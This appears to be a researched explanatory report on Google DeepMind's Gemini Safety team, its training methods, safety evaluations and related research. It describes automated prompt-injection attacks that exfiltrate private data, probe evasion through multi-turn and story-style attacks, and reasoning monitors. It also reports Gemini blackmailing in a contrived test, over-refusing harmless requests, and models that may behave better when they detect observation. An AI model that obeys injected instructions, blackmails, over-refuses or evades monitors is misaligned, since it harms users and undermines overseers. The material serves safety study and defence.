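# Google DeepMind's Gemini Safety team and the safety training of Gemini

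## What is the Gemini Safety team, and who leads it?

Gemini is a family of AI models built by Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The models work with text, images, audio and video, and they power Google's chatbot, parts of its search engine and services it sells to software developers. The laboratory's Gemini Safety team is accountable for the safety and fairness of the released models' behavior. This covers which requests the models decline, how they handle sensitive ones, and how well they resist attempts to misuse them.

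Training a model of this kind has two broad phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of text and other data, which gives it knowledge and fluency but no settled way of dealing with dangerous requests. The later stages, called post-training, turn the pretrained model into an assistant and shape its behaviour. Gemini Safety does much of its work in post-training.

Google describes the results in model cards and technical reports. A model card accompanies a model and briefly summarises its training, uses, limits and safety results. A technical report is a longer paper on a model family, with more detail on methods and evaluations. The Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) is Google's policy for identifying dangerous capabilities in its strongest models and matching them with safeguards.

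### Origins

The team is part of AI Safety and Alignment, a larger organisation that Google DeepMind announced in February 2024. "Alignment" means making an AI system's goals and conduct match what people intend. The new organisation took in existing safety teams and added specialists in generative models. Before the announcement, reporters had shown that Gemini could be prompted to write deceptive material about that year's US presidential election and to support false stories about the loss of the Titan submersible with made-up citations.

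Three groups have worked inside the organisation. Gemini Safety handles safety training for the current Gemini models. The AGI Safety and Alignment Team (ASAT) works on severe and existential risks from advanced AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical system that could do any task a human can. Voices of All in Alignment works on techniques for serving people whose values and viewpoints differ. For models already in use, the organisation's early priorities included preventing bad medical advice, protecting children and avoiding the amplification of bias.

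Anca Dragan became head of the organisation when it was founded. Dragan, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, had also worked at Waymo, the self-driving car company that shares Google's parent, Alphabet, and kept the Berkeley post after taking the new role. In *What to optimize for*, an invited talk in July 2025, Dragan discussed what robot arms, self-driving cars and Gemini should optimise, a question Dragan considers deeper and harder than how to make them do so. The question matters in practice to a safety team because a model rewarded only for being helpful will tend to help with the wrong things, while one rewarded only for caution will refuse harmless requests, which the field calls over-refusal.

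At the launch, Dragan also argued that work on present-day harms need not compete with work on catastrophic ones, since the technical remedies often overlap. Dragan considered it an open problem that a model may misbehave in a small fraction of cases, which testers struggle to find and which may turn up only after release.

### What the team is accountable for

In a job advertisement dated 12 March 2026, *Research Scientist, Gemini Safety*, Google DeepMind says the team is accountable for the "safety and fairness behavior" of its latest Gemini models. The team develops technology used in several product areas, including the Gemini app, Search and the Cloud API, which outside developers use to build Gemini into their own software. A fault in the team's work could therefore affect people who have never used the Gemini app.

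The successful applicant would post-train models that take in text, images, video and audio, and would work on agentic capabilities, meaning a model's ability to carry out tasks with tools. The job includes designing evaluations that expose gaps in the models' behaviour, running experiments to close those gaps, and improving "adversarial robustness", or resistance to deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave, with priority for high-stakes abuse. Google DeepMind wants the models to be safe and also "maximally helpful, and work for everyone", so on this description preventing over-refusal is as much the team's job as preventing harm.

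Other groups also influence this behaviour. Google DeepMind advertised for a *Senior Technical Program Manager, AI Safety*, in a posting that closed on 6 March 2026. The manager would make sure that safety training data arrived on time for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL), two kinds of post-training. SFT uses example prompts paired with the responses the model should give. In RL, developers score the model's own responses and make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The manager would coordinate with the teams that handle releases, model behaviour and long conversations, across offices in Mountain View, New York, London and Zurich. The job also includes managing long-term research in AGI safety, so the company plans the training of current models and the research on future ones as a single portfolio.

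The Frontier Safety Mitigation team, a smaller group within Gemini Safety, deals with the most serious forms of misuse. Google DeepMind's job advertisement *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Mitigations, DeepMind*, in circulation in June 2026, lists the team's domains as cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and conventional explosive threats; and harmful manipulation. The company asks the team to contribute to its commitments under the FSF. Members build evaluations and do red teaming, which means attacking a model on purpose to find its faults. They also develop in-model mitigations, which are safeguards trained into the model's weights, and out-of-model mitigations, such as filters on prompts or outputs. The company calls this approach defence in depth, meaning that an attacker who gets past one layer should still meet another.

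The list of domains has grown as Google has revised the policy. Google published the first FSF in 2024. Shah and Farquhar (2026), who work in ASAT, describe the later versions in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*. Version 2 clarified which security and deployment safeguards Google should have at each level of dangerous capability, and added a section on misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Version 3 added harmful manipulation, which is now part of the Frontier Safety Mitigation team's remit. Version 3.1 introduced Tracked Capability Levels for less severe risks, which carry lighter governance duties.

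Job advertisements indicate what an employer wants a team to do, but they are poor evidence of how much power the team has. None of these advertisements gives a headcount or budget for Gemini Safety, or describes what happens when the team thinks a model is not ready for launch.

### Who is in charge

Dragan remains the senior public figure for this work. In October 2026, Dragan and Raluca Ada Popa, a computer-security researcher, published *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, which presents Google's approach to safety and security for one of its Gemini 4 models.

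It is less clear whether Gemini Safety has its own head below Dragan. Google DeepMind does not name one in its advertisements for the team, but Dave Orr uses the title "DeepMind Gemini Safety lead" in an undated online profile. In early 2025, Orr was also in ASAT's leadership group with Dragan, Rohin Shah and Allan Dafoe, with DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg as executive sponsor. Orr therefore most likely holds the post, but because the profile is undated, this may not be true at the end of 2026.

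The leadership of Google DeepMind as a whole changed on 5 August 2026. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and Alphabet, and Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chief executive of Google DeepMind, told staff that Hassabis was giving up day-to-day management to become the laboratory's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously chief technology officer, now heads the laboratory as senior vice president and reports to Pichai. His responsibilities include Gemini model development, frontier research and the Gemini app.

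Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, pointed out that Kavukcuoglu did not inherit the title of chief executive. Nolan also described the lab as under commercial pressure, with its next flagship model months behind schedule and prominent researchers leaving for OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither Pichai nor Hassabis mentioned Gemini Safety in the messages to staff or announced any change to its remit.

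### The division of work with ASAT

Gemini Safety and ASAT developed within the same organisation and have easily confused names, but they differ mainly in the models they focus on. Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, describe ASAT, which Shah leads, as the team that aims to reduce existential risks from AI. It concentrates on more severe harms from more advanced AI "than the rest of GDM" does. It usually focuses on systems of roughly human "raw intelligence" that could speed up progress dramatically through other advantages, such as working faster than people do. Such systems would be more capable than the products Gemini Safety is responsible for, but well short of superintelligence.

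For a long time, ASAT deliberately limited its involvement with Gemini. Shah and Farquhar say this was because the current priorities for Gemini took a lot of effort and seemed poor analogies for future risks. By July 2026 the team had changed its mind. Shah and Farquhar now think today's models are probably similar enough to the systems that will substantially accelerate AI research for alignment progress to carry over. Some early choices may also persist in later systems. And if events move quickly, near-future Gemini models could themselves drive AI research, and would then be the models that need aligning.

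ASAT has acted on this through a work area called Deep Alignment. Its researchers look for projects likely to generalise to future systems, then work with Gemini teams to put them into production. They have also studied how post-training affects Gemini's safety. Farquhar and Shah concede that the older policy of focusing on future systems probably made ASAT late to useful work on present ones.

Recruitment posts for both Gemini Safety and AGI Safety show links between the two teams. Google DeepMind's *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training, DeepMind* (2026) advertises a Gemini Safety role working on agents and calls for close partnership with the AGI Safety team. An earlier post, *The GDM AGI Safety Alignment Team is hiring*, announced an ASAT subteam that would use models' internal workings to make them safer in production, and directed readers to vacancies in both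 AGI Safety and Gemini Safety.

Probes are an example of research that was used in the product. A probe is a small classifier that detects, for example, a harmful request by reading a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes on the way to an answer. ASAT's interpretability researchers, who study models' internals, worked on probes and helped implement Google's production safeguards against misuse. According to Shah and Farquhar, adding the safeguards was complex because it affected many parts of the company's infrastructure, and the FSF helped by prompting Google to start well before it needed them.

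Work under the FSF has also spread. ASAT did much of it in 2024, but two years later many teams across Google shared it. ASAT still drives internal governance for severe risks and conducts risk assessments with partner teams, but Shah and Farquhar say that it contributes to mitigations "less centrally". That is consistent with Gemini Safety having a dedicated mitigation team. It suggests a rough division in which ASAT works out what could go badly wrong with stronger models and how Google would know, while Gemini Safety trains and defends the model that ships. By ASAT's account, the boundary is less clear than it was in 2024.

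### The responsibility unit and the move to global affairs

In late August 2026, several outlets reported that Google was moving a safety team out of DeepMind. This was a third group, the AI responsibility unit of about 90 people. It was moving to global affairs, the division that handles Google's lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dated the transfer to early September, as part of a wider reorganisation. The story came from Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal, who had reviewed the internal email announcing the change, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026).

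The confusion is understandable, because the unit's subject matter overlaps with Gemini Safety's. Its staff test Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which the Frontier Safety Mitigation team builds defences against. They also study how chatbots affect their users, including psychologically. None of the reports names Gemini Safety or ASAT as part of the transfer.

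Members of the unit objected on two main grounds. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which relays the Journal's reporting, says they feared the move would compromise the independence of their research. They also expected that they would no longer know what Gemini's developers were doing, which would leave them unable to ask the right research questions and detect threats. Some asked to transfer to research teams that were staying in DeepMind, and the company refused.

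Google denied that the change would weaken its safety programmes. It told the Journal that many of its teams work on AI safety and responsibility, and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together would strengthen "their ability to inform safety for our models and products". This addresses the worry about scattered effort, but Google did not explain in the statement how a team in the policy division would keep up with the work of Gemini's developers, so the complaint about access largely remains. The reports date from before the transfer, so they describe what staff feared and cannot show whether the unit has since lost access or missed a risk.

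In April 2024, Google announced in *Building for our AI future* that it was moving Responsible AI teams from its research division into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Those teams may not be the same people as the unit of 2026, but the unit's staff gave a similar reason for wanting to stay.

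## How is Gemini trained and equipped to avoid harm?

Google's fullest public account of Gemini's safety training is the safety section of a technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025). The report does not attribute the work to specific teams, so Gemini Safety's share is unclear.

For example, someone might ask Gemini for the maximum safe dose of a common painkiller such as paracetamol. Most people who ask this have a headache or a sick relative, but a few may be planning an overdose and may word the question the same way.

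### Written policies and pretraining

Google starts from written policies against six kinds of output: child sexual abuse and exploitation, hate speech, dangerous content (such as promoting suicide), harassment, sexually explicit material, and medical advice that contradicts scientific or medical consensus. The policies apply whether the user types, speaks or uploads a picture. Google also specifies that the model should fulfil the user's request, and refuse only when no response could serve the user without breaking a policy. Any refusal should be respectful and make no assumptions about the user's motives.

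Developers turn the policies into metrics, mostly automated tests, which guide each round of training. For the painkiller question, the policies favour giving the standard dose limit, which is consensus medical advice, and rule out helping with an overdose.

Before pretraining, Google filters out data that violates its strictest policies, so that the model learns from less of the worst material. It also uses conditional pretraining, which usually means labelling text by type so that developers can later steer the model away from some types. Since Gemini 2.0, it has also measured how easily developers can steer the pretrained model towards different viewpoints and values, which helps with alignment later. Filtering can do little about the painkiller question, because the same pharmacology texts give both the safe dose and the toxic one, and a model trained without them couldn't help the person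 with the headache.

Expert opinion on what to filter can also reverse. In an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin recorded in December 2025, Rohin Shah of ASAT said that two or three years earlier, researchers had liked the idea of adding alignment research to the pretraining data so that models could help with such research. He said they would now rather remove it, because a model might pick up the persona of a malicious AI from it or learn enough about planned safeguards to evade them.

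### Fine-tuning on examples

SFT begins with prompts likely to elicit bad responses. Developers find them by probing Gemini with other models and tools, or by having people converse with it, and try to cover every policy across common uses. They look for responses that break a policy and for refusals when a harmless, helpful answer was possible. They write better responses partly by hand and partly with automated recipes, which Google describes as loosely inspired by Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method in which a model revises its own answers against written principles. Training Gemini on these better responses makes it more likely to produce similar ones.

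If an early version of the model refuses the painkiller question, a corrected response might give the usual adult limit, warn that cold remedies can contain the same drug, and explain when to call a doctor. If the user has just mentioned wanting to die, the corrected response might instead leave out the figures and offer crisis support.

### Reinforcement learning with two kinds of score

In the reinforcement learning stage, two systems score the model's responses. One is a Data Reward Model, which learns to predict people's preferences from their comparisons of several candidate responses to the same prompt. The other is a Critic, a language model that grades responses against a written rubric. The Critic needs no extra training data, so developers can revise the rubric without collecting new human judgments.

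Training uses the scores to make the model both less likely to violate policy and more helpful, while automated tests run throughout to catch unwanted changes. In the painkiller case, a lecture that never mentions a dose should score below a plain answer that gives the dose with a warning. If the user has hinted at suicide, a cheerful answer that gives the dose should score lowest.

Google gets more training and testing material from automated red teaming. Gemini models act as attackers, writing ordinary-language messages without access to the target model's internals. Other Gemini models judge the responses, and the attackers use the scores to improve their attacks. According to the *Gemini 2.5* paper, this yields thousands of informative examples an hour for each area under test, including unhelpful answers as well as unsafe ones. But the attackers, judges and target all come from the same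 model family, so they may share blind spots. Google also uses human red teamers.

### The trade-off with over-refusal

The model often has to decide without knowing who is asking. Refusing the painkiller question every time would fail many people with headaches to hinder a few, who could get the same information from the packet. But if the model always answers, it will sometimes give the figures to someone in danger.

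Google found that its Gemini 2.0 models were substantially safer than the 1.5 generation but refused a wide variety of harmless requests, so the developers worked specifically on reducing those refusals in Gemini 2.5. In Google's own tests, Gemini 2.0 Flash had 12.7% fewer policy violations in English text than 1.5 Flash but scored 13.2% lower on helpfulness. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave up part of that safety gain, with 8.2% fewer violations than 1.5 Flash, but scored 13.6% higher than 1.5 Flash on helpfulness. A model that makes better use of context can therefore reduce both policy violations and unnecessary refusals.

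### Testing before launch

After training, a group outside the development team runs what Google calls assurance evaluations. These cover the content policies, unfair bias, and risks specific to images, audio or video. The testers keep their prompts from the developers and share only high-level findings, so that the developers cannot train the model to pass the test. The results go to Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, which informs the release decision. For models with new or much stronger capabilities, Google also brings in outside testers. Testers might ask the painkiller question in wordings the developers have never seen, perhaps late in a long conversation about despair.

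Shah considers many pre-deployment evaluations overrated, but not tests of whether a model tends to misbehave. Small changes in post-training can change that tendency a lot from one version to the next. Shah said that before any launch, Google tests for present-day harms, such as help with suicide notes or incitement to violence, and will not launch a model if the results are bad enough.

For its Frontier Safety Framework evaluations, Google sets alert thresholds well below the capability levels it considers dangerous. Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed an alert threshold for assistance with cyberattacks but did not reach the dangerous level. Google responded by planning more frequent tests and speeding up work on mitigations.

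### Safeguards around the deployed model

Safeguards outside the model catch some of what training misses. For outside developers, Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)* lists filters that customers cannot configure and content filters with adjustable thresholds for common types of harm. Developers can also write system instructions, which are standing guidance for the model, or use Gemini itself as a filter when a decision needs more context. A hospital and a homework app could therefore treat the painkiller question differently. Google (2026) says in a responsibility update that it also applies stricter protections for users under 18 and monitors its products for misuse after launch.

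For Gemini 4 Argon, Google has added real-time defences against jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model out of its restrictions. Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon*, an Italian press report on the post by Dragan and Popa, describes three. The first analyses the request and the conversation around it. The second uses internal components to look for harmful inputs that seem innocuous. The third monitors the model's reasoning and can cut off a conversation that turns dangerous. Google also reports that the model itself blocks more chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear prompts than its predecessors.

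Google also varies the safeguards by user. Kovacs (2026), in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, reported that the model went first to selected cybersecurity defenders through the Fairwind Program. Defenders need to ask many of the same questions as attackers, so checking who they are can prevent refusals of legitimate requests that no filter on wording could prevent.

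### Training against hidden instructions

Some attacks come from a third party without the user's knowledge. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material the model will read, such as an email. For example, when the user asks for a summary of their inbox, the model might follow the hidden instructions and forward private data to the attacker. This can happen because current models do not always distinguish instructions they should follow from data they should only read.

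*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 to resist these attacks. Google DeepMind's Security & Privacy Research Team signed the announcement, *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025), so this work should not be credited to Gemini Safety.

The paper treats the attack as an optimisation problem. The attacker looks for the hidden text that makes the model send out private data as often as possible, averaged over many user requests and many pieces of private data. Since the attacker does not know the private data beforehand, effective hidden text has to work on many users.

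Shi and colleagues automated the search for such texts in three main ways. In Actor Critic, an attacking model repeatedly rewrites the text, guided by the estimated probability of success. Beam Search adds random tokens (words or fragments of words) and keeps those that raise this probability. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) tries natural-language scenarios, such as role-play, and uses only the target's replies. Against a Gemini 2.0 model without defences, at least one method succeeded in over 70% of test cases in every setting. A highly successful text could cost less than $10 to create.

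The researchers then built training data in three steps:

1. They generated varied conversations in which Gemini uses tools such as email and calendars, with simulated private data in the context.
2. They inserted hidden instructions that had already fooled the model.
3. They produced safe responses by adding a warning to the prompt not to reveal private information. They kept only responses that ignored the attack and completed the user's actual task.

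SFT on these examples teaches the model to continue with the user's request. The researchers added RL, which does not need the third step. They left the calendar tool out of training to test whether what the model learned would generalize to it, then ran new attacks against Flash versions of both models. The table gives the share of attacks that extracted a passport number.

| Scenario | Attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
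|---|---|---|---|
| Email (tool used in training) | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar (tool not used in training) | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The fall averages about 47 percentage points but is very uneven. Training nearly eliminated the attacks that rely on random tokens, while TAP still almost always worked with the calendar. Shi and colleagues suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater capability partly offset the training, because a model that is better at following instructions can also be better at following an attacker's.

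Testing Gemini 2.5 only with attacks designed for Gemini 2.0 would have made it look much safer than it was. The success rate fell from 92% to 18% when the researchers reused those attacks, and only attacks adapted to Gemini 2.5 revealed how vulnerable it still was.

In the calendar scenario, the hardest case, most of the protection evidently came from an external defence, the warning added to the prompt. The warning held TAP's success rate to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, and combining it with the trained Gemini 2.5 lowered the rate to 6.2%. But a blanket warning is awkward in a real product, because users sometimes want the model to share their private information with someone they trust.

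Gemini 4 Argon follows injected instructions in 0.7% of cases in Google's tests, according to Punto Informatico. This is much lower than the Gemini 2.5 figures, but without details of the tests, the results are not directly comparable. The drop is consistent with the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which found that the success rates of prompt injection were declining across the field.

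### Probes for dangerous requests

Google could check every prompt with a second language model, but this might double the cost of running Gemini. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) studied probes as a cheaper alternative, testing whether they could detect requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. Such requests are hard to detect because a criminal's question can look very much like a security engineer's.

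Gemini's activations form a list of numbers for each token at each of its layers. A probe takes the lists from a middle layer, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ for a prompt of *n* tokens, and turns them into a single score. The simplest kind multiplies each list by learned weights *w* and takes the average:

score = (1/*n*) × (*w*·*x*₁ + … + *w*·*x*ₙ)

If the score passes a threshold, the system can intervene. The probe adds very little computation because Gemini computes the lists anyway.

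Averaging token scores fails on long prompts. When the researchers hid attack requests in very large amounts of ordinary code, a simple averaging probe missed 99% of them because the few suspicious tokens barely changed the average. Using only the highest-scoring tokens avoids this problem, but a very long harmless prompt will usually contain some that score high by chance, and one probe of this kind flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

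The researchers selected a design between these extremes. It computes weighted averages over sliding windows of ten tokens and uses the highest one. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless long prompts, although it was trained only on short prompts. Training an older design on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

Because real attacks are rare, the researchers counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. They were more tolerant of false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions. By this measure, the selected probe had an error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as a classifier, but the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much.

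Combining the probe with a language model in a cascade did better still. The probe classifies the clear cases and passes uncertain ones to the language model. A cascade using Flash had lower error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars are wide.

The selected probe is much weaker against people who disguise their intentions. It missed 26% of attacks that built up over several turns and 42% of those that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. Flash missed 14% and 21%, respectively. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt. Their findings still informed the probes Google has deployed in Gemini, where even an imperfect check can stop less determined attackers. A cyberattack probe should not flag the painkiller question, and suicidal intent would require a different detector.

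### Why changes to the model are hard to make

Google could in principle fix every fault by retraining, but this is difficult in practice, as Shah explained to Wiblin. Google has to produce a single set of model weights that meets perhaps 100 requirements at once, including following instructions, speaking many languages, running fast and being safe. A change meant to improve one has "random downstream knock-on effects" on others. The over-refusal in Gemini 2.0 looks like an example. Shi and colleagues tried to prevent such effects by keeping their safe responses close to what the model would normally write.

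Wiblin asked whether this fragility makes it hard to respond quickly to new safety problems. Shah agreed "to some extent" and said that most of the tools for reacting to problems after release don't change the model's weights. Google can aim a filter outside the model at a specific prompt or problem and update it much more easily than the weights. Not every problem can be solved this way, though. Shah said that only a few safety improvements can go ahead at a time, and advised people who propose one to show exactly what it requires and why it won't damage anything else.

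### Agents

Filters are least suited to agents, because an agent can do harm through a series of steps that each look innocent, without anyone making a harmful request. According to the AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted by MIT, Google took an early step to address this by post-training Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, a model that operates software, to recognise high-stakes actions. Punto Informatico writes that Google trained Gemini 4 Argon to respect system boundaries, report bad results honestly and stop to ask for human confirmation. A separate monitor reads the agent's actions and written reasoning to block violations early.

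In June 2026, a few months before that release, Google DeepMind advertised for a senior scientist in Gemini Safety to rethink safety post-training. DeepMind described output filtering, refusal tuning and policy guardrails as "surface-level" methods designed for single-turn interactions, and "not enough for agents that plan, act, and adapt". The scientist would develop SFT and RL methods that build safety into the model's weights, which Shah considers the hardest part to change. They would also find ways to measure whether training makes models safer in deployment, "not just on benchmarks".

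## How well does Gemini's safety training work?

Google's model cards are the most regular public record of how well the safety training works. They show how each model compares with an earlier one, but not how often either fails.

### Google's published scores

The tests in the cards are automated. Text-to-text safety measures how often the model's written answers break Google's content policies. Multilingual safety measures the same thing across several languages, and image-to-text safety measures it for prompts that include a picture. Google also scores the tone of the model's refusals and counts over-refusals, which it calls "unjustified refusals".

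The table gives the results, in percentage points, from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026). A rise means the model got worse in every row except tone, where it means the model improved.

| Test | Gemini 3 Pro against 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro against 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Text-to-text safety | −10.4 | +0.10 |
| Multilingual safety | +0.2 | +0.11 |
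| Image-to-text safety | +3.1 | −0.33 |
| Tone of refusals | +7.9 | +0.02 |
| Unjustified refusals | +3.7 | −0.08 |

Gemini 3 Pro violated the text policies much less often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it did worse on images and refused more requests it could have answered. Google says the newer model keeps unjustified refusals "low", which may be true even though they increased.

The changes are absolute, meaning that Google subtracts one model's violation rate from the other's. Google gives no starting rates in these tables, so it is hard to judge how large a change is in relative terms. A four-point rise could make violations five times as common, if the rate went from 1% to 5%, or only a fifth more common, if it went from 20% to 24%. Similarly, the 10.4-point improvement would remove most violations if the rate started at 12%, but only about a fifth of them if it started at 50%. Even with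 a starting rate, readers could not tell how often ordinary users meet a harmful answer, because that depends on how closely Google's test prompts resemble real requests.

The automated grading also makes mistakes. Google expects the scores to vary, so its staff check flagged responses by hand. For both models, they found the losses were overwhelmingly false alarms or "not egregious". This is reassuring about the worst outcomes, but Google does not report the same check on the gains. The grader may also have wrongly flagged harmless answers from the old model, which could make the gains look larger than they are.

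The grading is so noisy that the score changes in Gemini 3.1 Pro, all under 0.4 points, probably mean little. Google wrote that the model "outperforms" Gemini 3 Pro on safety and tone, although two of the three safety scores were slightly worse. An online review, *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, more accurately called the numbers "a wash".

An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a clearer setback. In 2025, a Google spokesperson confirmed that it performed worse than its predecessor, 2.0 Flash, on both text and image safety. The text figures in the technical report are consistent with this. In the summary of *Gemini 2.5*, Google wrote that the 2.5 family "maintain robust Safety metrics" while becoming much more helpful. The result shows that a newer Gemini model is not necessarily safer, though Google has since replaced 2.5 Flash several times.

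Google reports steadier results for the later Flash models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* reports that the model outperformed Gemini 3 Flash on safety and tone. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* describes 3.7 Flash as similar to 3.6 Flash, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* describes 3.8 Flash as similar to 3.7 Flash. Readers cannot combine these comparisons into a long-run trend, because Google keeps revising the tests and warns that new scores are not directly comparable with those in earlier cards. Several small declines could also add up without any one card showing it, because each model could still be "similar" to the last.

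Google has widened its range of tests for Gemini 4 Argon. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on how well the safeguards withstand jailbreaks, whether the model recognises tests or underperforms on purpose, and "specification gaming, cheating and overreach". These faults matter more for agents than the tone of a refusal does. Google's prompt-injection figure for Argon is also a rate, which is easier to interpret than a change from an unknown starting point.

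Google also has specialists red-team the models by hand. Gemini 3 Pro met the company's launch thresholds for child safety, and the specialists found it as safe as 2.5 Pro or safer on the content policies generally. They also looked for problems beyond the strict policies and found nothing egregious. Google says the model's two main risks are jailbreaks, which it calls an open research problem, and possible deterioration over long conversations. The specialists who tested Gemini 3.1 Pro reported that it was about as safe as 3 Pro.

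The models have become more capable, so a failure of the training could do more harm. When Google tested Gemini 3 Pro for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, it found the model's information accurate and "occasionally actionable". It described the information from Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think, a mode for harder problems, as "actionable", though the model still failed to give sufficiently complete instructions for critical stages. Google judged both models to be below its dangerous capability levels. Gemini 3.1 Pro also succeeded almost every time on three tests of situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances) that no other model had solved consistently. One concerned how often anyone was overseeing the model. Such skills could eventually make safety scores less trustworthy, because a model that can tell when it is being observed might behave better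 at those times.

### Which stages of training matter

A model card reports the results of the whole training process, so it cannot show which stage produced them. In June 2026, ASAT's interpretability researchers published three informal studies that examined the stages more closely.

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* applied Gemini's SFT to versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only gone through pretraining, then compared the resulting models with the released versions, which had also gone through RL.

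Some tests measured unsafe answers to harmful prompts and refusals of harmless prompts that look harmful. Others put the models in ethical dilemmas or gave them strong incentives to reach a goal by breaking a rule. In a programming task, the models had to speed up an algorithm, and an automated grader checked whether they cheated. The researchers also used 50,000 anonymised prompts from users of AI Studio, Google's tool for developers, but they warn that many of the problems flagged in this test are probably false alarms.

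The SFT-only models and the released models had "remarkably similar" results across the tests, which the researchers had not expected. They concluded that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from the combination of pretraining and SFT, which makes SFT a good place to intervene. They cautioned against applying the finding to other model families and said it might not hold for future versions of Gemini.

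One commenter suggested that Google's post-training team may be "just bad at safety RL", and added that the tests might miss the properties that RL affects. The experiment cannot rule out either possibility, because it measured what Google's RL had achieved and not what better RL could achieve. RL meant to make Gemini more capable may also damage its safety, and safety RL may then repair the damage. In that case, the scores would end up roughly where SFT had left them even though the safety RL had helped. To check this, the researchers would need a version of the model trained with the capability RL but without the safety RL.

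Another commenter asked how much of the effect comes from SFT and how much from pretraining. The comparison doesn't show this either, because every model in it had gone through both.

### Why removing bad examples often fails

If SFT shapes so much of Gemini's behaviour, an obvious way to remove a bad trait is to delete the training examples that display it. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, dated 14 June 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind investigated why this often works surprisingly badly. They studied three traits that Gemini shows after SFT:

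- Negative emotion: a tester repeatedly tells Gemini that it is wrong, and an automated grader rates the emotion in its replies from 0 to 10.
- Date confusion: Gemini doubts that the year is really 2026 when it summarises documents from that year. The test has 800 prompts.
- Blackmail: Gemini resorts to blackmail in a fictional office scenario, which the researchers call "highly contrived".

They considered seven explanations for why such traits survive filtering. Broadly, the cause could lie in pretraining, in the prompts used for SFT, or in the responses the model learns to imitate. Another AI model, called the teacher, often writes those responses.

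To separate these causes, the researchers used 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo 3, an open model that did not show the traits. They fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on these prompts several times, each time with responses from a different source. One set of responses came from Olmo's original training data. Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, wrote the others.

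Date confusion and blackmail persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the responses, but not when the responses came from Olmo's data. The prompts and the pretrained model were the same in both cases, so the difference must have come from the responses. Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the researchers switched from Gemini's usual prompts to Olmo's, and the source of the responses made little difference.

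The researchers then swapped Gemini's and Olmo's responses to small groups of prompts. About 7% of the prompts led to responses that mentioned a date. Swapping the responses to just these prompts was enough to cause date confusion when Gemini's were used and to prevent it when Olmo's were used. Yet deleting this group from the training data had almost no effect. The researchers found the same pattern for blackmail with the roughly 5% of prompts that led to role-play. They think Gemini blackmails largely because it tends to play along with a role.

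Blackmail was also easier to introduce than date confusion. Its rate went up even in a run where the researchers used Gemini's responses for only 89 of the 10,000 prompts. All 89 came from a set of safety questions that at least one of the models had refused.

These results count against several of the seven explanations:

| Possible reason why a trait survives filtering | What the experiments suggest |
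|---|---|
| Mild examples slip past the filter, and the model generalises from them | Still possible |
| Unrelated responses carry hidden traces of the teacher's traits, which a model with the same starting weights picks up | Unlikely, because traits passed between Gemini models with different starting weights |
| The data teach the model that it is Gemini, so it adopts traits it linked with Gemini in pretraining | Unlikely in its simple form, because the three traits behaved differently |
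| The model infers what sort of assistant would give such responses, and that sort has the trait | Still possible, with mild support |
| The prompts do not cover the test situation, so the model falls back on pretraining | Unlikely for date confusion and blackmail, open for negative emotion |
| Certain prompts cause the trait whatever the responses | Unlikely for date confusion and blackmail |
| Pretraining fixes the trait, whatever SFT follows | Unlikely for date confusion and blackmail |

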